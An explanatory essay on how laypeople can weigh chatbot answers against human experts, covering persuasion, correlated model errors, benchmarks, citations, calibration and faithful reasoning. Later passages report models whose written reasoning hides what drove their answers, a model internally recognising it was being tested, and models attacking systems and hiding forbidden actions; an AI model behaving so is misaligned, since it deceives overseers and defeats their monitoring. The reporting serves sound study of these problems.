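Chatbots are even better than skilled debaters at changing people's opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders on British policy questions. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, were paid to research them and could earn bonuses. On a 100-point scale, the debaters moved people's agreement 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters.

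The systems' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters they had coached, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing errors. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Most of the change in opinion had faded when the researchers followed up five to ten months later, but a patient may act on advice the same evening.

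Fluency is evidence of knowledge only if knowledgeable sources are fluent more often than ignorant ones. Suppose 80% of doctors who know the answer reply fluently, and 40% of those who don't. If a doctor has a 50% chance of knowing the answer, a fluent reply raises that chance to 67%. But if a chatbot replies fluently 99% of the time whether or not it is right, a fluent reply leaves a 50% chance that it is right unchanged.

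The experiments don't directly test Goldman's suggestion, because each conversation had only one persuader and nobody to rebut false claims. Hearing both sides might help. But if a chatbot made 37 claims and a doctor had time to answer only five, a patient counting unanswered points would side with the chatbot even if many of its claims were false.

### When two sources agree

A patient who is unsure about one chatbot's answer can easily ask another. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence that the answer is right if they tend to make the same mistakes.

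Suppose chatbots A and B each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64 questions in 100 and both are wrong on 4. When they agree, the chance that they are right is

0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 94%.

If B simply copies A, they always agree, and the chance stays at 80%. In between, suppose B repeats A's errors 60% of the time. A is wrong on 20 questions, so both are wrong on 12. B's other 8 errors fall on questions that A gets right, leaving 72 that both get right. The chance that a shared answer is right is then

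0.72 / (0.72 + 0.12) = 0.72 / 0.84 ≈ 86%.

Goldman made the same point with a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Even if the guru is usually right, the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond his own word. More generally, Goldman held that B's agreement adds evidence only if B is more likely to agree with A when A is right than when A is wrong. In the 60% example, B agrees with A on 90% of the questions A gets right and 60% of those A gets wrong, so B's agreement adds a little evidence.

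Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. One possible exception is a pharmacist who copies every answer from a reference work she chose because she knew it was good. Her choice is some evidence for its answers, even though she doesn't check each one. A patient who picks a second chatbot because it is free provides no such evidence.

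*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often language models fail together. It tested 15 models from nine developers, including some of the leading models of mid-2026, and calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if two models' errors are independent and 1 if they always fail on the same questions. The correlation averaged 0.46 on a mixture of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. If A and B are each right 80% of the time, those figures would mean that B repeats 57% or 51% of A's errors, and that a shared answer is right about 86% or 87% of the time. The 60% in the example is therefore close to what happens with real models.

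Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In Chen's results, it reduced the average correlation from 0.53 to 0.46 on the easier tests and from 0.40 to 0.38 on the harder one. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 models that anyone can download on true-or-false claims. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. When the researchers read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, pairing different model families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the researchers read the activity in another way.

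Models can also choose the same wrong answer when several are available. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Unlike the 60% in the worked example, this figure counts only questions that both models got wrong. More accurate models had more similar errors, so agreement between models may not become better evidence as the models improve.

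In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a layperson could not have known which one.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, the panel is worth about

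n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. For nine models with a correlation of 0.39, that is 9 / 4.12, or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the test items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

Agreement still has some value. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement between models can identify correct answers better than process reward models, which grade the steps of a model's reasoning. It also finds that the benefit depends on the models making different errors.

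Asking the same model again is less useful. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which models answered each question 50 times. On difficult science questions, when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Newer models would get more of these questions right, but a model can repeat a mistake as consistently as a correct answer.

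Human experts aren't fully independent either. Goldman thought it extremely common for people in the same field to have learned from the same few authorities, and two doctors may consult the same reference work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of three AI models had an average correlation of 0.77 in forecasting, while correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. If these correlations applied to the yes-or-no example, agreement between two models would raise the chance of a correct answer from 80% to only 82%, while agreement between two people would raise it to about 90%. Forecasting is very different from pharmacology, though, and doctors with the same training may be less independent than forecasters.

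These results complicate Bell's claim that agreement helps in judging AI systems as it does in judging people. Bell lists training data and post-training among the ways AI systems differ from people, but says such differences don't seem to affect how laypeople should choose between sources. Similar training is a likely reason models make the same mistakes, so it affects how much weight their agreement deserves. For the two medicines, a pharmacist who checks her own reference work without also asking a chatbot would probably give a better second opinion than another chatbot.

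### Licences, examinations and benchmarks

Goldman treated credentials as another form of agreement. Examiners who pass a doctor vouch that she has learned methods and facts they accept, so a licence is only as reliable as the profession's own knowledge. Goldman cited the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise.

The nearest equivalent to a credential for an AI system is a benchmark, a standard set of questions with known answers. Models take some of the same examinations as doctors. *Why AI Won't Tell You the Right Diagnosis* (Makarova, 2026), an article on the Russian site Hi-News, says that chatbots already do better than most doctors on medical examinations. But the same result can mean something different for a model than for a person.

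A written medical exam covers only a small sample of medicine. A person's result is still evidence of their wider knowledge, because someone who can answer a few hundred unseen questions has normally studied for years and can answer many others. Doctors must also examine patients under supervision before getting a licence. Examiners can therefore reasonably assume that a new doctor knows how to ask a confused patient what other medicines they are taking, even if no question tested it.

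A model may never have had to do any of that, and it may have seen the questions, or very similar ones, in its training text. Makarova describes a large Oxford study, published in *Nature Medicine*, which found that people trying to make sense of symptoms did no better with chatbots than without them. The problem was the communication between people and chatbots rather than the chatbots' medical knowledge.

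Passing a pharmacology examination shows that a model can produce the relevant facts, and a model that fails is a poor choice for questions about medicines. But passing doesn't replace tests of the other skills that a licensed doctor has had to demonstrate.

Benchmarks can be faulty too. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined a test of more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that all 37 models got wrong. In some cases, the models agreed because the question was flawed. Ding found that part of the models' apparent confidence on multiple-choice questions came from an option's position in the list, and a patient asking a chatbot a question doesn't provide such a list.

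Licensing exams also differ from benchmarks in who controls the test. A licensing body sets the questions, keeps them secret and can later revoke the licence. An AI provider can run many benchmarks on its own model and publish only the flattering results. Outside evaluation is closer to a professional exam, especially if the evaluators write new questions and publish every result. Approval by a body such as NICE is closer still, but it covers a particular product for a particular use, whereas people ask general chatbots about anything. Marchal and colleagues call for new ways of evaluating AI sources, so that people can base their trust on demonstrated competence.

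Even a well-qualified source may have a stake in the answer. Goldman cites a study of reports on cancer drugs in which 38% of those funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by drug companies. With a chatbot, the interests to check are its provider's.

### Track records that expire

Goldman thought that an expert's track record might be the layperson's best evidence. He argued that laypeople can check an expert's answer even if they didn't know the right answer when the expert gave it, because it can become obvious later. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone standing outside on the day can see whether she was right. Similarly, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can tell whether it works after the repair.

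Medicine offers fewer such moments, partly because patients often recover without treatment. Even if a patient learned that a doctor was right in 19 of 20 similar cases, the doctor's real accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to nearly 100%, because 20 cases is a small sample.

AI systems can be easier to judge by track record than people, because a model's record can be much larger than a person's and open to everyone. If testers ask a chatbot 1,000 questions about medicines and it gets 970 right, its real accuracy on questions like those is probably between 96% and 98%. No doctor could answer that many questions for each new patient.

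But the track record describes only the version that the testers used. Suppose an older version gets 950 of 1,000 questions right, and an update corrects 30 of its errors but introduces 20 new ones. The score rises to 960, but the old record is now misleading for those 20 questions, and the patient's question about two medicines could be one of them. Ding ran into this problem in research. Nobody had recorded the exact versions of the models that gave the original answers, so Ding had to repeat part of the experiment with versions that were on record.

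Doctors also change as they learn new treatments and forget old ones, but rarely overnight. Goldman suggested that when an expert has a proven record, laypeople can expect the people she trains to be good too. Similarly, a new model may be good if its developer's earlier models did well. It probably also shares some of their weaknesses, since Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company tended to make more similar errors.

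A good track record may also not carry over to slightly different questions. Chen asked models to write their own answers to graduate-level science questions that are normally multiple-choice. Every model tested failed on the same 12.7% of the questions. Chen concluded that the shared failures came from the form of the questions rather than their subject. A chatbot that can pick a dangerous drug combination out of four options might therefore miss it when a patient describes the pills by their colour.

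People also find open questions harder than multiple choice, but patients have a rough idea of which abilities go together in a doctor. A doctor who can manage a complicated case of heart failure can almost certainly read a prescription. Nobody has as much experience with chatbots, and which abilities go together may change with each new version.

### Error rates for AI and doctors

The most useful track record for a patient would compare the chatbot and the doctor on the same questions. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) reports such a comparison, in which Microsoft's system correctly diagnosed 83% of complex medical cases in a simulation and did better than the doctors. That is a good reason for a patient with a puzzling illness and a long medical record to want the system's opinion.

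It is weaker evidence about ordinary questions. Complex cases favour a source that can recall thousands of rare diseases, but most patients don't have rare diseases. A simulation also provides the relevant findings on request, while a real patient may forget to mention them. A system could be better than doctors at diagnosing difficult cases but worse at finding out that someone with a headache has been taking twice the recommended dose of a painkiller.

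Results for general chatbots are less impressive. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports that in one test, a fifth of the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic". A patient can't decide from that figure whether to ask a doctor instead, because doctors would also get some of those questions wrong. Nor is it comparable with Microsoft's 17%, because the systems, the questions and the standards for a bad answer all differed.

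"AI" is too broad a category to compare with people on accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues checked claims that people and AI systems made on the same task, and found that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders while others were far less accurate. A patient who hears that AI makes fewer mistakes than doctors still needs to know whether that is true of the system on their phone.

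Error rates also don't measure how serious the errors are. Suppose a chatbot gets 3% of questions about medicines wrong and a doctor gets 5% wrong. If one in ten of the chatbot's errors is dangerous but only one in fifty of the doctor's, the chatbot gives three dangerous answers per 1,000 questions and the doctor gives one. A patient would be safer with the doctor, even though the doctor makes more mistakes.

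## Checking the claim itself, and looking inside the source

Patients need error rates mainly because they cannot test the answer themselves. When a claim can be tested directly, it matters much less who made it. The clearest examples come from mathematics, where AI systems produced two famous results in 2026.

### Claims that need no trusted source

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the Jacobian conjecture is false. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, formulas that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space around each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map can be undone near any point. According to the conjecture, the whole map can then be undone, so no two inputs give the same output.

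Alpöge's counterexample, which he found with the AI model Claude Fable, turns the numbers x, y and z into these three:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone who remembers school arithmetic can confirm that the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second input, for example, the last formula gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. The remaining step is to check that the Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. It is −2, which can be confirmed with a page of algebra or in a moment on a computer.

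The mathematician Terence Tao called this "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. Finding the example was much harder. For a map of this size, about 1,300 coefficients in the determinant all have to cancel, so a blind search would almost certainly have failed. On the day of the announcement, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz separately confirmed the result with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

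Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen point out in *Jacobian Conjecture* that the AI did not explain why the example works. They could explain which combinations of x, y and z appear in the formulas, but not the numbers in front of them. Tao later gave a geometric explanation, though he had no fully satisfactory reason for one step. Whether the counterexample is correct does not depend on these explanations, on whether Claude Fable believes anything, or on who would answer for a mistake.

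*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), a blog post from the same week, shows why checking the claim directly was more reliable than taking a chatbot's word. Its author asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample appeared. Claude replied that the problem was still open and had no known counterexample, probably because its training text predated the discovery. Substituting the three inputs into the formulas would have shown that Claude was wrong.

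Most proofs take longer to check. In December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves every point of a space in a regular way, and an invariant subspace is a smaller flat region, such as a line or plane through the origin, that the operator maps into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind used in quantum physics, has one. The paper constructs an operator that has none. Only specialists can follow the argument, but Anthropic also published it in Lean, a language for writing proofs in such detail that a computer can check every step.

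A layperson who accepts the computer's verdict still relies on other people for part of the check. *Lean* (2026), a post on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that some people answer announcements of Lean proofs by pointing out that the program guarantees only what someone asked it to check. If the formal statement differs from the original problem, the computer may have verified a proof of something else. According to the same blog's *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges in its own files that no machine compared the two statements, and lists small differences between the formal proof and the paper.

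Outsiders can make that comparison. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes rebuilding the proof from its source files, running it through three separate checkers and tracing each definition back to its basic parts. The formal statement matches the Hilbert space problem. Go Check Yourself also deleted the condition that the subspaces be "closed", which makes the statement false, and the checker correctly rejected the altered proof.

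Human mathematicians go through the same process. In January 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen, two respected specialists, announced a proof that every such operator does have an invariant subspace. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras, someone found a gap in the proof within days, and Gallardo and Cowen withdrew the paper when they could not close it. Their credentials were a reason to take the proof seriously, but checking it settled whether it was valid.

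Most expert advice can't be checked the way a proof can. If a doctor gives a patient a 70% chance of living another five years and the patient dies in the second year, the forecast may still have been good. Only the results of many such forecasts could show otherwise. If a client takes a lawyer's advice to settle for $40,000, nobody will learn what a jury would have awarded. People can question the reasoning behind such advice, but they have to judge most of it by judging the source. The two-medicines case falls between these extremes, because the patient can't work out the pharmacology but can read the leaflet or call a pharmacist.

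### When a check is worth the cost

Nobody can check everything, so people need some idea of which answers to check. Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, d the chance that a check would catch the error, and L the loss from acting on the wrong answer. If catching the error avoids the whole loss, a check that costs c is worth making when

c < p × d × L.

Suppose an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, a check would catch 90% of errors, and a mistake would cost $2,000. The check is then worth up to 0.05 × 0.9 × $2,000 = $90. A ten-minute call to a pharmacist would easily be worth it, but a $300 consultation would not. If the mistake could cause kidney damage costing $200,000, the check would be worth up to $9,000, and the consultation would be well worth paying for.

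The value of a check depends as much on its chance of catching an error as on the chance that there is one. If asking the same chatbot "are you sure?" catches only 20% of its errors, that check is worth $20 in the first example. It might still be worthwhile, since it takes a few seconds, but it would leave most of the risk. A client without legal training who reads over a lawyer's strategy might catch 5% of the errors, which makes the reading worth $5.

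Checks can also raise false alarms. If a check wrongly rejects 4% of correct answers, and each false alarm costs $200 in unnecessary appointments, the average loss is 0.95 × 0.04 × $200 = $7.60, which reduces the $90 to about $82.

The rule applies to both doctors and chatbots, but the numbers may differ. A second opinion on a doctor's advice often means another appointment, while a chatbot's answer about medicines may take a minute to compare with a database. In other cases a doctor may be easier to check, because the patient can ask her what she looked up and get a truthful answer. The hardest number to estimate is usually p, the chance that this particular answer is wrong. The sources an answer cites and the confidence it expresses seem to help in estimating p.

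### Whether cited sources exist and support the claim

A citation should make a claim easier to check by telling the reader where to look, but the source has to exist and support the claim. Hancock's court statement included citations to sources that did not exist.

Chatbots working from memory have often failed there too. Walters and Wilder's *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023) found that 55% of the references GPT-3.5 produced were invented, compared with 18% for GPT-4. Linardon and colleagues (2025) asked a later model, GPT-4o, to write literature reviews on three mental health conditions. Thirty-five of its 176 citations, about 20%, were to works that don't exist. The share was 6% for depression but nearly 30% for two less-studied conditions, where readers would most need dependable citations.

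Many chatbots now search the web before answering, so the pages they cite usually exist, and checking that a link opens is less informative. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Wu and colleagues (2025) split medical answers into separate statements and compared each with the source cited for it. Even when GPT-4o had web search, its sources failed to support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. Newer models may do better, but these results show why it isn't enough to confirm that a cited page exists.

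A statement may be true even if the source cited for it doesn't support it. A chatbot might correctly say that two medicines are dangerous together and cite a page that mentions only one of them. The patient then can't check the answer by reading the cited page, and has some reason to doubt the other citations.

Human experts also cite sources for claims that aren't in them. Baethge and Jergas (2025) reviewed research on quotation accuracy in medicine and found that about 17% of the references in medical journal articles misrepresented the source, and that roughly half of these errors were serious. That is lower than the 30% for GPT-4o, though the two figures come from different kinds of text and different methods. Inventing a source is much rarer among human experts and can end a career. Readers of medical journals can therefore usually assume that a reference exists, a habit that misled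 people when they first used chatbots.

For the two medicines, the patient should open the cited page and look for both drug names in the same warning. This takes a minute and requires no knowledge of pharmacology. It won't show whether the page is out of date or whether the warning applies to someone with kidney disease, so a patient with a complicated medical history would still need a pharmacist.

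### Confidence and calibration

If a source's stated confidence were lower when it was more likely to be wrong, people would know which answers to check. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If a chatbot gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 90 of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 75 are right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. A source can be well calibrated without being very accurate, as long as its stated confidence is equally low.

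Averages can hide poor calibration. Suppose a chatbot gives 50 answers with 90% confidence and gets 40 right, then gives another 50 with 60% confidence and gets 35 right. It is ten points overconfident on the first group and ten points underconfident on the second, yet its average confidence of 75% matches its overall accuracy. Researchers therefore usually group answers by confidence and average the size of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, which here gives an error of ten points.

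*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on questions ranging from science trivia to logic puzzles from law school admission tests. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. Someone who relied on their stated confidence would check too little. If an uncaught error would cost $2,000, a check that catches 90% of errors is worth $216 at the 12% error rate implied by the models' confidence, but $378 at the actual rate of 21%.

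The models were most overconfident on hard questions and somewhat underconfident on easy ones. In one test, Michael and colleagues gave a model a person's sex and current age, then asked it to predict the person's age at death and estimate the chance that the prediction was close. They could calculate the true probability from American life tables. When "close" meant within a year, the models' estimate was 34%, but the true probability was about 10%. Across this test as a whole, confidence matched accuracy much more closely in models that reason at length before answering. Their average confidence was 53.5% and their accuracy was 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the simpler chat models.

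Doctors show a similar pattern. Meyer and colleagues (2013), in *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests*, gave 118 doctors written descriptions of patients to diagnose. The doctors were right about 55% of the time on the easier cases and 6% of the time on the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. Their confidence was therefore a poor guide to when a second opinion would have helped most.

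People may still be better calibrated than some models on the same task. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested people and five models on new yes-or-no questions that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. People got 66% right and thought they had got 70% right. All five models overestimated their accuracy by at least 20%, although the better ones were about as accurate as the people. As they grew less sure, people became less overconfident, often admitting that they were guessing, while most of the models became more overconfident. These were older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT o1, so the gap may have changed since.

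Part of the problem comes from post-training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six freely downloadable models before and after post-training, and found that it made them slightly more accurate but much worse calibrated. The researchers then showed each model a question with a possible answer, presented either as the model's own reply or as the user's suggestion, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, by an average of 16 to 27 points depending on how the researchers asked.

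This result is surprising because a sycophantic model should be more confident in the user's answer. It also suggests a simple improvement on asking "are you sure?". A patient can open a new conversation, present the chatbot's answer as their own idea, and ask how likely it is to be true. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this kind of framing improved calibration, though they tested it on multiple-choice questions rather than medical conversations.

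Good calibration would help only if people understood how confident the model was. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) had people read models' answers and estimate how likely each was to be right, then compared these estimates with the probabilities the models assigned internally. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and their estimates were worse than the internal probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

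Much of the information was in the models' internal probabilities, but their ordinary prose did not convey it. When Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording to match those probabilities, so that a doubtful answer began with a phrase like "I'm not sure", people's estimates improved. Providers could make this change themselves, though people comparing answers may be less likely to prefer one that expresses doubt.

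Showing a model's confidence is less helpful if that confidence is wrong. In a second experiment by Sun and colleagues, people answered a question, saw a model's answer, and could then change their own. Seeing the answer made them more accurate by 5.6 to 7 percentage points. But their overconfidence, initially about 4 points, rose by another 4.2 points when they saw only the answer and by 7.6 when they also saw the model's confidence. Seeing the confidence had no significant effect on their accuracy. A patient who saw a model's answer would be right more often, but would also be less likely to call the pharmacist when wrong.

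### Reasoning that the layperson cannot follow

When people cannot easily check a claim, they may want to know how the source reached it. Language models are opaque, but so are doctors to most patients. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, argues that this makes the demand for transparent AI less compelling than it seems. A doctor could make her reasoning fully clear only to a patient with similar training. Yet people reasonably defer to doctors and engineers when their lives are at stake.

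Ross argues that people want transparency because it gives them evidence that a source deserves trust, and that they can get such evidence in other ways. Patients trust doctors because boards and licensing bodies verify their expertise, not mainly because they believe doctors are morally good. If institutions can also verify opaque AI systems, refusing to use them would mean giving up benefits in medicine, farming and disaster forecasting.

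The main objection is that other doctors can examine a doctor's reasoning even though her patient can't. A second cardiologist can read the first one's notes, look at the same scan and say where she went wrong. Not even the engineers who trained a language model can go through its parameters in this way. The institutions that Ross relies on also depend partly on reasoning that experts can follow. Examiners ask candidates to justify a treatment, and hospital staff investigating a death ask the doctors what they were thinking.

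In practice, colleagues rarely examine a doctor's reasoning, since most appointments involve only one doctor. But they can when something goes wrong, and the doctor knows this. An institution that verified AI systems would have to rely much more on testing their answers. Ross's argument therefore supports using a well-tested opaque system, but doesn't show that opacity has no disadvantages.

Ross doesn't give opaque AI a general licence either. Adapting Hardwig's account of when laypeople may defer, Ross proposes three conditions for using it where people could be seriously affected:

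- Neither people nor transparent systems have done the task on the scale intended for the AI.
- Transparent systems could not practically do it.
- Nobody can give a satisfactory explanation of the system in the time available.

Checking whether two known medicines interact would probably fail the second condition, because an ordinary database can do it and a pharmacist can see which entry produced the warning. A chatbot may still help by interpreting a patient's misspelt question and explaining the result, as long as the database supplies the answer. An opaque system would be easier to justify for a question about a rare combination of illnesses, for which no table exists.

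The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Ross quotes, went further in 2019, writing that she had yet to find a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box. She suggested that many researchers lacked training in building models people can interpret. Her examples were mostly predictions from tables of data, such as who will commit another crime. Her argument is weaker for language models, because no transparent system comes close to a modern one at answering questions in ordinary language.

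### Evidence of reliability instead of an explanation

In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) developed a fuller account of how people can justifiably believe the results of an opaque system. Their account, computational reliabilism, adapts reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, a person with good eyesight who sees a tree outside is justified in believing it is there, even if she knows nothing about how eyes work. Similarly, Durán and Formanek argued, researchers can be justified in believing the results of a computer simulation that nobody can follow step by step, if they have evidence that the simulation is reliable.

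They listed four kinds of evidence, which apply to a medicines chatbot to different degrees. One is verification and validation, which tests whether the software carries out its design correctly and whether its results match the world. Testers can compare a chatbot's answers with known drug interactions, but it has no exact design to verify, because training rather than a programmer set its parameters. Another is robustness. If the chatbot says the same medicines are dangerous when the patient uses their brand names but safe when the patient uses their generic names, at least one answer is wrong. The other two are the system's history of successes and failures and the judgement of subject experts.

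The account explains why understanding isn't necessary for justified belief, and it applies equally to people and machines. A doctor doesn't fully understand how she reaches her own judgements, but her training, her results and her colleagues' opinion are evidence that those judgements are reliable. The account also fits the biologists' use of AlphaFold2.

Reliabilists have long faced the problem of deciding which process to assess. When a chatbot answers a question about two medicines, one could describe the process as "answering questions", "answering questions about medicines" or "answering questions about this rare combination for someone with kidney disease". It might be 98% reliable under the first description, 95% under the second and 60% under the third. The patient needs the last figure, but testers are least likely to have it. The same is true of doctors, though a doctor may notice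 that a case is unlike those she knows and refer the patient to someone else.

Knowing how reliable a system is also does little to help a patient contest an answer. A patient who learns that a system is right 95% of the time can't tell from that figure whether it overlooked their kidney disease. If the system gave its reasons, and those were its real reasons, the patient could at least see whether the disease was among them.

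### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to solve the problem. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually led to the answer. They test this by adding a detail to the question that shouldn't affect the answer and checking whether it does.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when A was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern and gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

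In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested newer models, trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In the two-medicines case, a patient might add that their sister, a nurse, thinks the combination is fine. If that remark changes the chatbot's answer, the reasoning may still discuss only pharmacology.

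Written reasoning may become less revealing as models improve. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

People misreport their reasons as well. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings. None mentioned the position, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them. Likewise, a doctor whose prescribing has shifted after a few free lunches from a drug company may sincerely cite the clinical evidence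 as her reason.

An explanation can be sound even if it is unfaithful to how the answer was produced. If a chatbot writes that both medicines slow the heart, a pharmacist can check whether they do and whether that makes the combination dangerous. The pharmacist can check a doctor's explanation in the same way. Faithfulness matters when someone is looking for a hidden influence, such as a pharmacy chain's instruction to favour its own brand, because the written reasoning might defend the brand on medical grounds and leave the instruction out.

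Hidden influences are easier to detect in a model than in a doctor. A tester can ask a model the same question a thousand times each with and without the instruction, then compare the answers. No one can run that comparison on a doctor, who can't forget the lunch and see the same patient again. The patient can't test the chatbot this way because the provider controls the hidden instructions, but an auditor with access could.

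### What interpretability can show

Interpretability researchers try to find out how a model works by examining its internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes between reading a question and producing each piece of the answer. For years, Anthropic's team hoped to break a model down into understandable parts and describe how they work together. According to Lindsey, the team has now moved towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Smith reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's researchers had also already turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems. A patient therefore shouldn't expect that anyone will soon explain, step by step, how a chatbot reached its answer about the medicines.

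Partial insight has been easier to achieve. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool that describes a model's internal activity in ordinary language. One copy of the model turns a list of numbers representing that activity into a short text, and a second copy tries to recover the numbers from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for recovering them accurately, so the text has to carry much of the same information.

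Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped reveal cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested, although it hadn't written this. This matters because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would produce misleading test results. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. A description might help the second copy recover the numbers and still mislead a human reader, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings by other methods.

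Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor a model's internal activity directly, because its written reasoning may come to reveal less. Researchers also use interpretability to investigate incidents, such as models attacking real computer systems or trying to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. If a chatbot gave a patient dangerous advice, a similar investigation might show whether a hidden instruction or the patient's own hopeful wording had influenced it, whereas a hospital inquiry cannot examine a doctor's brain for such influences.

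Such tools are better suited to detecting dishonesty than ignorance. If a model's internal activity represented two medicines as dangerous while its answer called them safe, a monitor might catch the mismatch. But if the model had learned from an outdated source that they were safe, its internal activity would match its answer. The monitor would find nothing wrong, and the patient would still need the pharmacist's reference work to catch the error.

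## How people trust AI and human experts in experiments

Few patients will test a model's calibration or read its sources before deciding whether to trust it over a human expert. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on how people choose between AI and human advice. Some found that people prefer human advice and others found that they prefer AI advice, partly because the experiments measured different things.

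### Trust, ratings and changed answers

Some researchers ask people how much they trust a source. Others ask people to rate a piece of advice on qualities such as accuracy or clarity, often without saying who wrote it. Others measure behaviour, such as whether people follow the advice or how far they change their answer after hearing it.

The usual measure of a changed answer is weight on advice. A person estimates some quantity, sees an adviser's estimate and may then revise their own:

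weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

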